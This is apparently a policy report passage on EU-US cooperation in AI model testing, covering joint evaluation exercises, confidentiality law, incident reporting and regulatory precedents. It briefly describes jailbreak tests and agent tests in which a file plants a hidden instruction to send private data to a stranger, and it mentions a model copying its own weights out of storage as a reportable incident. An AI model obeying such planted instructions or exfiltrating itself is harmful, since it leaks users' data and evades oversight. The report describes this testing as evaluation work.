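The testers knew that the first two tests were probably too easy for current models. They were more interested in learning how to test together than in the scores, as they explained in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

On the mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The three teams exchanged code and logs and found two causes for the differences. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their software extracted the final answer from the model's working in different ways. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Without the logs, an outsider might have concluded that the teams had tested different versions of the model.

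On the reading test, the American team scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3, on a scale that rewards answers for containing the right words and no extra ones. The gap came from differences in the instructions given to the model, not from a mistake this time. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. The American figure is closer to the best the model can do, so it matters more to a regulator worried about determined attackers. The British figure is perhaps closer to what a casual user would get.

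The American institute also ran the language test on its own. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The AI Office's part in the pilot is unknown. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced each member's documented role in the joint exercises and found that the pilot's organisers had named only the three leaders and credited everyone else with "input".

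### Safeguards in ten languages, February 2025

The Network presented a larger exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led a test of whether models' safeguards work in different languages, and Britain led a part on cybersecurity.

For the language tests, Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Many were requests for help with violent or non-violent crime, invasions of privacy or breaches of intellectual property, and some were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Reviewers who knew the language then judged whether each answer was acceptable.

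Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reported that on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, without revealing which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% for one and 14% for the other.

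A third model graded all the answers in the exercise, and human reviewers checked its grades. They disagreed with it in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. The most common problem was that the grader had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. An authority that relied only on such a grader would underestimate the danger.

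Some disagreements were more about law than language. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright safeguards in Canada, where copyright in the poem had expired in 2016, fifty years after Eliot's death. EU copyright generally lasts seventy years after an author's death, so a European reviewer might have marked the same answer as a failure. Two authorities can share all their prompts and answers but still need separate marking schemes where their laws differ on what is being tested. Tests of dangerous abilities are easier to share because acts such as hacking a power plant are illegal everywhere.

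In the cybersecurity part, Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each. It also ran 13,000 prompts from an unpublished French benchmark ten times each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), omits the success rates and focuses on method. The network's members had learned from the pilot to agree on prompts and software before starting, which saved time later. They also warned readers not to treat the results of either part as a judgment on whether any model was safe to release.

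Neither the AI Office nor the US centre is known to have run a model in this exercise. Both helped analyse the cybersecurity results, although Adan and colleagues rated the evidence for the two bodies' roles as weak.

### AI agents, July 2025

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Nine members took part, not including the United States. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led those on cybersecurity.

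In the tests on fraud and leaks, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages (the earlier languages, minus Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi). Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send someone's private data to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

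These figures combine failures of safety with failures of competence. An agent failed if it helped a fraudster, refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canadian reviewers noticed that agents working in Farsi often left a crime half-finished because they could not use the translated tools. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved. Automated graders did worse than in February, disagreeing with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

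The AI Office's main contribution was to the cybersecurity tests, which it ran alongside Britain and Australia. This was the first documented time it ran models in a joint exercise. The three bodies gave two open models ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench challenges and at each of 79 tasks from another benchmark, Intercode. They then changed one setting at a time to see the effect of each.

The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference. In one set of runs, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench, and the other model in 56.5% and 8.2%. The same two models might therefore seem like skilled hackers to someone who saw only the Intercode figures and harmless to someone who saw only the Cybench ones. Doubling the amount of text that a model could process before the test stopped made almost no difference. Raising the "temperature",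 a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's scores and barely affected the other's. On Intercode, the average score of the more sensitive model fell by about 39% between the lowest and the highest temperature.

Faults in the tests also lowered the models' scores. One task description misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

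Adan and colleagues describe the AI Office's role as execution without design, because it ran tests that others had written. They found no record of it contributing tasks, tools or scoring rules to any of the exercises. Running other people's tests is a reasonable way for a new office to learn, but when it investigates a company, it will have to choose the tasks itself and defend the choice. The joint exercises have given it little documented practice in doing either.

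The United States contributed indirectly in July 2025. CAISI, as the US centre was then called, had published online the version of Cybench that the testers used and the software that turned the models into agents. The AI Office therefore ran American test software without any American official taking part. This may be the most practical transatlantic cooperation in the series, and it needed no agreement between the governments.

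### A new name and the American role in 2026

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members also confirmed a change of mandate. At the San Francisco launch they had also worked on synthetic content and general principles of risk assessment, but the new name covers only the science of testing. The American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025. The narrower mandate probably made it easier for the US to stay in the Network.

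The US centre skipped the July exercise but remained in the Network, as its hosting of the San Diego meeting showed. Its stated reasons for taking part had changed, however. At the launch, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* referred to a scientific basis for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation". By February 2026, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, the centre wanted testing practices that would promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promised to keep advocating for US interests in the Network.

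Britain coordinates the Network in 2026, and the work so far has been to write guidance. In February the members published their points of agreement on automated tests. Later in the year they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice, for independent testers. They meant it to complement NIST's guidance on testing, so American methods continue to influence what the AI Office and others use. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Seoul meeting, still lists the United States as a member. No known public record shows what the US centre has done in the Network since it was renamed again in the autumn.

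There has been less joint testing than work on shared documents. In October 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The last one with a documented contribution from US officials dates from February 2025, and they helped only with the analysis.

### When a gap between two results means something

If the AI Office and the US centre ever compare results on the same model, they will have to work out whether a difference is real. For example, each might draw 100 hacking tasks at random from a large pool, and the model might complete 40% of the AI Office's tasks and 52% of the US centre's.

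A gap of 12 points looks serious, but one body may simply have drawn harder tasks. The standard error of the difference measures how much the gap would typically vary through such luck. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and each body uses n tasks, it is:

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 100] ≈ 0.07

The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the gap is only 1.7 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about two before they doubt that luck explains a gap. If the true success rates were equal, luck would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve. With 400 tasks each, the standard error would halve to 3.5 points, the same gap would be 3.4 standard errors, and luck would produce one at least that large less than one time in a thousand.

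In the July 2025 results, the larger model passed 57.1% of the tasks on fraud and leaks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, with 156 tasks in each language. If we treat these as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 5.6 points, so the 9.7-point gap is again about 1.7 standard errors. The headline figures alone are therefore weak evidence that the model is less safe in Farsi. Since the Farsi tasks were translations of the English ones, comparing the results task by task could give a clearer answer.

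Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Ten attempts at each of 40 Cybench challenges provide less information than one attempt at each of 400 different challenges, because a model that fails a challenge once will often fail it again. In the cybersecurity tests, Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

A gap between two test scores that is too large to be chance may still come from how the tests were run rather than from the model. In the pilot's reading test, the American and British scores for the same model differed by 9.4 points, though each team put its own margin of error at less than half a point. Different prompts caused the gap. The two bodies can use statistics to see when they need to look for a cause, but they have to read each other's settings and logs to find it.

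### Relying on an American test

The US centre has produced the kind of test the AI Office might want to use. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how the American and British institutes jointly tested the model in 2024, during a limited period of access before its release. Suppose the AI Office received a similar report today, showing a model breaking into industrial control systems.

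The AI Office would first have to establish whether the US testers had used the version of the model on sale, an earlier one or one with reduced safeguards. A result from a version with reduced safeguards is good evidence of what the model can do if its safeguards fail, but much weaker evidence of what a customer in Europe could make it do.

The AI Office would also need to know the number of tasks and attempts, the prompts, the tools, the other settings, and who or what graded the answers. The grade would be hard to dispute if software had confirmed that the model reached the control system. If another model had judged this from the logs, the AI Office would want to know how often human reviewers agreed with it.

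These details matter even more when a test finds no danger. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a control system has shown that it can do so, even if the testers could have prompted it better. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had poor prompts, too little time or a misnamed file. The AI Office could therefore give more weight to an American report that a model is dangerous than to a report that it is harmless.

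The Network's members have already agreed on much of what such a report should contain. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, testers should set their objectives in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, state the uncertainty in their results and check the logs for problems. If the US centre followed this advice, the AI Office could answer most of its questions from the centre's reports.

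The members did not agree on what testers may keep secret. Canada's institute later argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold material that could help attackers or spoil the test, such as task sets on hacking or chemical and biological weapons. This exception is sensible, but it covers the tests the AI Office most needs to understand. A published American report on hacking tests would probably leave out the tasks, so the AI Office would have to ask for them privately.

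The AI Office would also have to consider what the US test was for. France's institute advises testers to decide first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. The US centre tests models to inform security officials and help developers improve their products. The AI Office has to decide whether a company has broken the law, which may depend on what the company knew and when, and even an excellent test of the model might not show that.

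How much of this the AI Office needs depends on how it uses the report. Even a brief summary would be enough to justify asking the developer for documents. If the AI Office used the report as evidence for a fine, the report would have to withstand challenges from the developer's lawyers, and the AI Office could hardly defend a test whose tasks and logs it had never seen. If it repeated the test itself, the American result would only have to be good enough to show it where to look.

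Common methods could also make enforcement harder. A developer might argue that the AI Office had departed from guidance that its own staff helped to write, for instance by using fewer tasks or a less realistic set-up. The US centre helps to shape that guidance and has instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation, so it has a motive to favour methods that are slow or demanding for a regulator. This risk seems smaller than the benefit, because the Network's guidance consists of recommendations and an office that can show it followed good testing practice will usually be in a stronger position in court. The AI Office would still need to give good reasons whenever it chose a different method.

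## Exchange of confidential information and incident reports

The tasks, settings and logs from US AI tests often contain developers' confidential information, as do reports of accidents and attacks. Each authority must comply with its own confidentiality laws before sending such material to the other.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission share

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* obliges the Commission, and everyone else who helps to apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. The Commission may request only data that it strictly needs, and it must delete the data when it no longer needs them. The fifth paragraph deals with foreign authorities. It allows the Commission to share confidential information outside the EU on four conditions:

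- the exchange is necessary;
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements;
- the recipient is a "regulatory authority";
- the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

Even then the Commission may refuse.

No such arrangement with the United States is publicly known for information gathered under the AI Act. The EU-US arrangement on AI for the public good concerns joint research rather than regulators' files, although a US official called it the first sweeping AI agreement between the two sides, as the engineering institution IET reported. The AI Office has gone further with Singapore. The European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) announced a signed arrangement on information exchange, joint testing and standards. The announcement does not mention confidential information, so even this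 closer partnership may not meet the fourth condition.

The US centre may not meet the third condition. The AI Act does not define "regulatory authority", but NIST, which houses the centre, describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. Elsewhere the Act uses "public authorities in a third country" for foreign government bodies in general, which suggests that the drafters chose the narrower phrase deliberately. The narrow reading, which would exclude the centre, seems stronger, although one could argue that the paragraph exists to protect confidential information and that a testing body may do this as well as a regulator. The Commission might avoid the problem by signing an arrangement with the Department of Commerce, which is a regulator because it enforces export controls. A developer could object that export controls have little to do with the safety of AI models.

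Developers may also classify too much as secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised the Act for letting companies obstruct or delay oversight merely by asserting confidentiality. This seems overstated for general-purpose models, because the Commission can fine a developer that withholds information. The criticism is stronger for exchanges with US bodies. If a developer marks every page of a file as a trade secret, the AI Office has to dispute the marking, remove pages or withhold the whole file from its US counterparts.

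### American secrecy law

Article 78 limits what the AI Office can send but does not prevent it from receiving American information. US law is the main obstacle to receiving it.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets or similar business information unless the law authorises it. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. The Act makes no exception for allied governments. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the authorisation must come from a statute or from a regulation properly based on one, so a joint statement by ministers is not enough.

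In 2012, Congress passed a law that allows the US Food and Drug Administration to share certain trade secrets from drug factory inspections with foreign governments. In 2017, the agency agreed confidentiality terms with the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency that let it send them complete inspection reports. The US centre is not known to have a comparable statute.

Under US freedom-of-information law, anyone may request an agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from outside the federal government. It protects a developer's own documents well, but the centre's findings less clearly, because government testers produced them. Other exemptions cover classified records and internal drafts. All of these exemptions allow an agency to withhold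 a record from the public, but none authorises it to share that record with the EU.

Some federal laboratories work with companies under cooperative research agreements, which allow the laboratory to withhold commercially sensitive results from the public for up to five years. It is not publicly known whether the centre's agreements with developers take this form. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, as memoranda of understanding, and their confidentiality terms are not public.

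According to FedScoop, the US institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback jointly with one foreign partner, its British counterpart. A year later, NIST (2025) described security tests of the companies' systems that the two institutes had completed together, after which both companies published accounts of the resulting improvements. This shows that the US and British institutes can share findings about American models when the developers cooperate, although the British institute has no power to impose fines.

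The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 2007 on protecting the classified information they exchange. It covers the Commission, so there is a legal channel for sharing classified results, but no similar channel is known for AI developers' business secrets. The agreement would be of limited use in a case against a company, because the Commission could hardly base a fine on a document it was not allowed to show the company's lawyers.

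American officials would also have to consider European freedom-of-information rules. People can ask the Commission for documents it received from abroad, although it can withhold them to protect commercial interests, investigations or international relations. The US centre would probably want a written promise that the Commission would consult it before releasing anything.

### How a waiver works

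A developer can remove most of these obstacles with a waiver that allows one authority to give specified information to the other. Trade-secret rules protect the owner of the secret, so the owner's consent removes the main reason for withholding it. Competition authorities in Brussels and Washington often ask for waivers when they review the same merger.

For the power plant model, the developer might grant a waiver that lets the US centre send its test report and logs to the AI Office, on condition that the AI Office does not pass them on. The waiver could also specify whether the AI Office may use the report as evidence or only to decide what to investigate. The Commission could use a similar waiver to send information to the US centre. It would then rely on the developer's consent rather than on Article 78(5), so it would matter less whether the centre is a regulatory authority.

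A developer's waiver cannot permit the disclosure of other companies' secrets, such as the layout of the plant's control network, or declassify anything. The US centre would still need permission from its superiors. The US government can also discourage developers from sharing. In October 2026, the Trump administration dropped a request that developers withhold unreleased models from Britain's institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph.

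The bigger difficulty is that a developer whose model did badly in an American test has almost no reason to sign a confidentiality waiver, whereas companies that want a merger approved have a strong reason to. If developers sign only when the results are good, the AI Office will get too favorable a picture of their models.

The AI Office can sometimes get the same facts without a waiver. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most capable models, requires developers that have signed the code to give the AI Office a report by the time they put a model on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. Developers must also say whether input from governments or other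 outsiders influenced their decision to go ahead. They may redact the report only where national security laws require it.

The developer attaches reports by outside evaluators only as far as its existing confidentiality obligations allow. A secrecy clause in its agreement with the US centre could therefore prevent it from attaching the centre's report. But if the centre had told the developer that its model could break into a power plant, the developer could hardly leave that danger out of its own assessment. The AI Office could also ask the developer for the centre's report under Article 91, if it knew that the report existed. The centre might not be free to reveal that, because the existence of an unpublished test may itself be confidential.

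### What testing bodies should tell one another

Where secrecy law permits sharing, the centre must still judge whether it is wise. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers this question for the British and American institutes, which have better access to leading developers than the other members of the International Network. At their first meeting, the members promised to share research findings and test results "as appropriate", which gave them wide discretion over what to share.

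Thurnherr expects sharing information to bring the institutes closer to agreement. This would spare companies conflicting demands and make it harder for them to move to the country with the weakest standards. Sharing could also increase trust in the two governments that know most about advanced models, and it could save other institutes from repeating work.

However, a developer with no legal duty to inform an institute may stop doing so if the institute handles its secrets carelessly. Leaks could help criminals or foreign rivals. Even a test result can show a competitor which line of research is promising. Thurnherr also mentions the staff time that sharing takes, the risk that every institute will adopt the same mistaken method, and the difficulty of correcting a strategy once others have copied it.

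To weigh these considerations, she asks two questions about any information that would be useful to share. Could it include sensitive or proprietary material? Could it advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked? If the answer to both is no, the institute should share it. A clear yes to either is a reason to keep it from the Network, and unclear answers call for a decision case by case. She sorts the information into three groups:

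- "No Brainers", to share by default: lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and for managing risk, test software, and definitions of an AI incident;
- "Gray Area", to decide case by case: early research, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed test methods, and test results shared after a model's release;
- "High Trust", to withhold from the Network for now but perhaps share with a close ally: reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, and proprietary information such as a model's weights.

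The "No Brainers" carry little risk. Agreeing on what counts as an incident, for example, would make it easier to set up international reporting later, and sharing software lets other institutes start testing sooner.

It is harder to decide whether to share information in the "Gray Area". Forecasts help governments prepare, but a forecast of a particular misuse might encourage a criminal to steal the model. Detailed methods enable more institutes to test models, but they include techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities. Results shared after a model's release help governments agree on what current models can do, but sharing them can damage the institute's relations with the developer, depending largely on how much detail it passes on.

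A leak of "High Trust" information could do serious harm. A report of a break-in at a developer might help other governments prepare for the misuse of a stolen model, but thieves could also use it to find the developer's vulnerabilities. Test results shared before release could reach the developer's competitors.

Thurnherr presents the scheme as provisional. Her categories are broad, and two test results can differ greatly in how sensitive they are. She also notes that good relations with companies would matter less if the British and American institutes gained the power to compel them to share information.

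### When the recipient can fine the developer

The two questions in Thurnherr's scheme mostly concern what would happen if information reached the wrong people. The scheme does not single out the AI Office as an enforcer, but developers also have reason to worry about information that never leaks, because the AI Office can use it to fine them. The scheme therefore needs a third question about whether the recipient could use the information against the company that supplied it.

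This question mainly affects the advice on test results that name a company, since the US centre could still share standards and software by default. Thurnherr recommends deciding case by case whether to share such results once the model is on sale, but the US centre would have good reason to withhold them from the AI Office unless the developer agreed.

Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) notes that the centre depends on what developers choose to tell it. Suppose it tests 20 models a year, and developers withdraw five of them when they learn that the AI Office will see the results. The AI Office would receive 15 reports instead of none, but the centre would lose a quarter of its access and gain nothing. The AI Office might therefore favour an exchange that the centre would be right to refuse, even if both cared only about safety.

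The loss might be smaller than this, because a developer that has signed the code already has to tell the AI Office about its model's systemic risks. An honest developer therefore has less to fear from the centre's report. But the developer writes its own report and can choose what to emphasise. The centre's testers may be blunter, and results from versions with reduced safeguards can look alarming out of context.

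American aviation offers a possible model. Pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA rather than to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. The regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but not for accidents or crimes. This gives pilots a reason to be candid, and the regulator still learns which dangers are common.

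The US centre could similarly tell the AI Office that several recent models had become better at attacking industrial equipment, without naming them. But anonymity would be much weaker than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of leading AI developers. If the centre reported that one of the five models it had tested that month could break into a power plant, European officials could probably guess which one. General warnings about trends would still be useful, especially since the centre no longer publishes reports, as Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) noted. To share a result about a named model, the centre would do better to ask for a waiver, perhaps after the developer has had time to fix the problem.

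### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report the incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

An incident is serious under the Act if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. It also sets deadlines, which run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's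 involvement:

| Result of the model's involvement | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model contributed, even without proof. The code allows it to delay the report only in exceptional circumstances.

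The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. The developer also describes its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the developer updates the report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and adds an analysis of the causes and any related patterns, such as near misses. The developer keeps the records for at least five years.

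Suppose attackers use the power plant model to wreck a plant's control systems on 1 March, and the developer discovers its model's role on 6 March. The first report is due by 8 March and an update by 5 April. If the developer resolves the matter on 1 May, the final report is due by 30 June. If the operator had restarted the plant the next morning, the disruption might not count as irreversible, and the developer would probably have five days instead of two for the first report, under the rule on cybersecurity breaches.

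A near miss alone does not trigger a report. If the plant's operator stopped the attack in time, the AI Office might learn of it only as part of a pattern in a report about something else.

Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the code does not grant immunity, and the AI Office can use a report to decide whom to question. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by November 2026. Developers that have not signed the code must still report incidents under Article 55, but the code's deadlines do not apply to them. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

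Article 73 of the Act separately requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first, to report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). If a fault in the general-purpose model inside such software caused a death, the software company would report to a national authority and the model's developer would report to the AI Office. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised companies with both duties to align their reporting where possible.

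### What American authorities would learn

The federal government depends largely on what developers volunteer, although some states have their own reporting laws. The US centre could learn from the European reports how a model contributed to an attack, which safeguards failed and whether the developer had seen earlier warning signs. It could then add the same kind of attack to its tests. The code does not expressly limit reporting to harm in Europe, so the AI Office might receive a report about an American incident that no federal agency has received.

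The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected the AI Office to receive unique information from developers. They urged it to seek close collaboration with other jurisdictions while protecting trade secrets and taking account of security risks. *Looking ahead* similarly recommends a regular channel for incident reports between the AI Office and its British counterpart, with a guide to the two sides' definitions. It would keep highly sensitive cases, such as cyber incidents at AI companies, separate from this channel.

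Article 78 also applies to incident reports, so the AI Office cannot simply forward them to US bodies. But it can send a warning that contains no secrets. In the power plant case, it could describe the type of control system the attackers targeted and the precautions operators should take, without naming the developer or explaining how its safeguards failed. That would be enough to protect other plants, but not to improve a test of the model.

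### A common form and a contact point

An agreed form would help both authorities recognise when two reports describe the same event. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed basic components for incident reports, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, those affected and the circumstances. The European form already covers most of this. The OECD's reporting framework is a natural starting point for a transatlantic version, since the United States and most EU countries are OECD members. The European Commission (2025) already aimed to align with that framework where possible in its draft guidance on high-risk systems.

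The most useful addition to the incident report form might be a waiver box that a developer could tick to let the AI Office pass all or part of the report to a named US agency. A developer would have good reason to agree when outsiders had attacked it or misused its model and it wanted help from both governments. It would be more reluctant when its own safeguards had failed. The European rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing would not bind an American court, and the victims' lawyers might try to obtain the report from the US agency.

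A contact point would matter most in urgent cases. When a developer has two days to report damage to critical infrastructure, the AI Office has little time to find out who in Washington can act on a warning. Each side could name a duty officer, with a deputy and a secure way to send documents. They could test the connection a few times a year. The contact should be a post rather than a person, given how often the US centre has changed its leadership. Neither side would need a new law, because the officers could exchange warnings that contained no secrets from the first day and ask the developer for a waiver when they needed to share more.

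## Coordinated investigations and remedies

After two authorities have warned each other about a dangerous incident, both may want to investigate the developer. EU and US officials have decades of experience cooperating on competition law, consumer protection, drug factory inspections and aircraft certification. Their experience shows what the AI Office and an American partner would need to coordinate their investigations.

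### Competition law

In September 1991 the US government and the European Commission signed an agreement on competition cases. It covers the Commission, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer law. Each side undertakes to:

- notify the other when a case may affect the other's important interests;
- exchange information, with meetings of officials at least twice a year;
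- coordinate investigations into related conduct where this helps both;
- consider requests to act against conduct on its own territory that harms the other side ("positive comity");
- take the other side's important interests into account in its own cases ("negative comity").

Neither side has to hand over information if its own law forbids disclosure, so companies' secrets normally cross the Atlantic only with a waiver.

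France challenged the 1991 EU-US agreement on competition enforcement, and in 1994 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to conclude it alone. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, therefore approved it in 1995. A binding agreement on AI enforcement would probably need the same approval, although a purely administrative arrangement between two offices would need less.

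In 1997 the Justice Department made the first formal request to act. It suspected several European airlines of favouring Amadeus, a booking system that some of them partly owned, over its American rival SABRE, and asked the Commission to investigate. In 2000 Air France promised SABRE terms equivalent to those it gave Amadeus, and the Commission closed its case. SABRE got a remedy in Europe without US officials having to investigate a French airline, but the process took three years, and formal requests have remained rare.

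A second agreement, signed in 1998, sets out when the authority that makes such a request should suspend its own case. That authority normally does so if the conduct mainly concerns the other side's territory and the other authority commits enough resources and reports on its progress. The agreement does not cover mergers.

Authorities that cooperate can still reach different decisions. In 2001 the Justice Department and the Commission worked closely together in reviewing General Electric's attempt to buy Honeywell, another American company, for more than $40 billion. The Justice Department accepted the deal in May on condition that the companies sold Honeywell's helicopter engine business and let another firm service some of its smaller engines, but the Commission prohibited it in July.

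Much of the disagreement was about economics rather than facts. The Commission feared that General Electric would sell its engines and Honeywell's electronics in packages that smaller rivals could not match. American officials thought such packages would lower prices, and that the law should not protect competitors from a more efficient company. An EU court upheld the prohibition in 2005, but only because the two companies competed directly in some markets, and found that the Commission had not proved its theory about packages.

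In 2002 the authorities agreed on best practices for cases in which both review the same merger. These encourage the authorities to align their timetables and encourage companies to grant waivers. Cooperation went much better in a later case, when the American company Cisco bought Tandberg, a Norwegian maker of videoconferencing equipment, in 2010. Cisco promised the Commission that other firms' equipment would work with its own, and the Justice Department took this promise into account when it closed its own investigation.

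The AI Office could copy notification and coordination without much risk, since the General Electric case shows that an authority can consult its partner and still decide for itself. Comity is riskier. It suits competition law partly because both sides have large companies to defend, but most of the leading AI developers are American, so a duty to consider the other side's interests would fall mainly on the EU. If the AI Office also suspended a case in favour of an American inquiry, it would set aside powers that its partner might not have.

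### Consumer protection

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 gives the FTC unusual freedom to help foreign authorities. The FTC can share documents from its consumer protection investigations with a foreign law enforcement agency. It can also use its powers to gather evidence for that agency, even if the conduct breaks no American law. The Act's definition of a foreign agency includes organisations made up of foreign states, which should cover the European Commission.

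The foreign agency must promise to keep the material confidential and use it only for law enforcement. It must also be enforcing a law against fraud, deception, or practices "substantially similar" to those the FTC can pursue. Before gathering evidence for another agency, the FTC considers whether that agency would help it in return, whether helping would harm the American public interest, and whether the practices are likely to hurt many people. The Act also lets the FTC protect what it receives from abroad against freedom-of-information requests.

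By 2019 the FTC had answered more than 130 requests for information from more than 30 foreign agencies and issued more than 115 legal demands for evidence on their behalf. It also used the Act to investigate Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating site for people seeking affairs, after hackers published data on some 36 million users in 2015. The FTC shared information with the Canadian and Australian privacy authorities. In 2016 the site's owners settled with the FTC and made enforceable promises to the other two authorities.

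The SAFE WEB Act solves the US centre's main problem with evidence, because Congress authorised the FTC to disclose it. However, the FTC can always refuse, and its power to disclose evidence, which Congress last renewed in 2020, expires in September 2027.

### Medicines and aviation

Medicines regulators go further and accept each other's inspections. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but its chapter on drug factories did not work in practice for almost two decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to confirm that each member state's inspectors were as capable as its own. The two sides agreed a new chapter in 2017, after the change in American secrecy law, and the FDA recognised the last member state in July 2019.

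Each side now normally relies on the other's reports about factories in the other's territory but can still send its own inspectors. This saves companies from duplicate inspections and lets both authorities concentrate on factories in countries where the risks are greater. The regulators spent years checking each other's inspectors before they accepted each other's results. They could accept them because both sides already had inspectors who enforced broadly similar manufacturing standards, whereas AI testing does not yet have an established profession of this kind.

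Aviation shows what can go wrong even when both sides have mature institutions. Under an EU-US agreement in force since 2011, the authority responsible for an aircraft's design certifies it, and the other authority relies on much of that work while examining selected points itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then approved it for Europe. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

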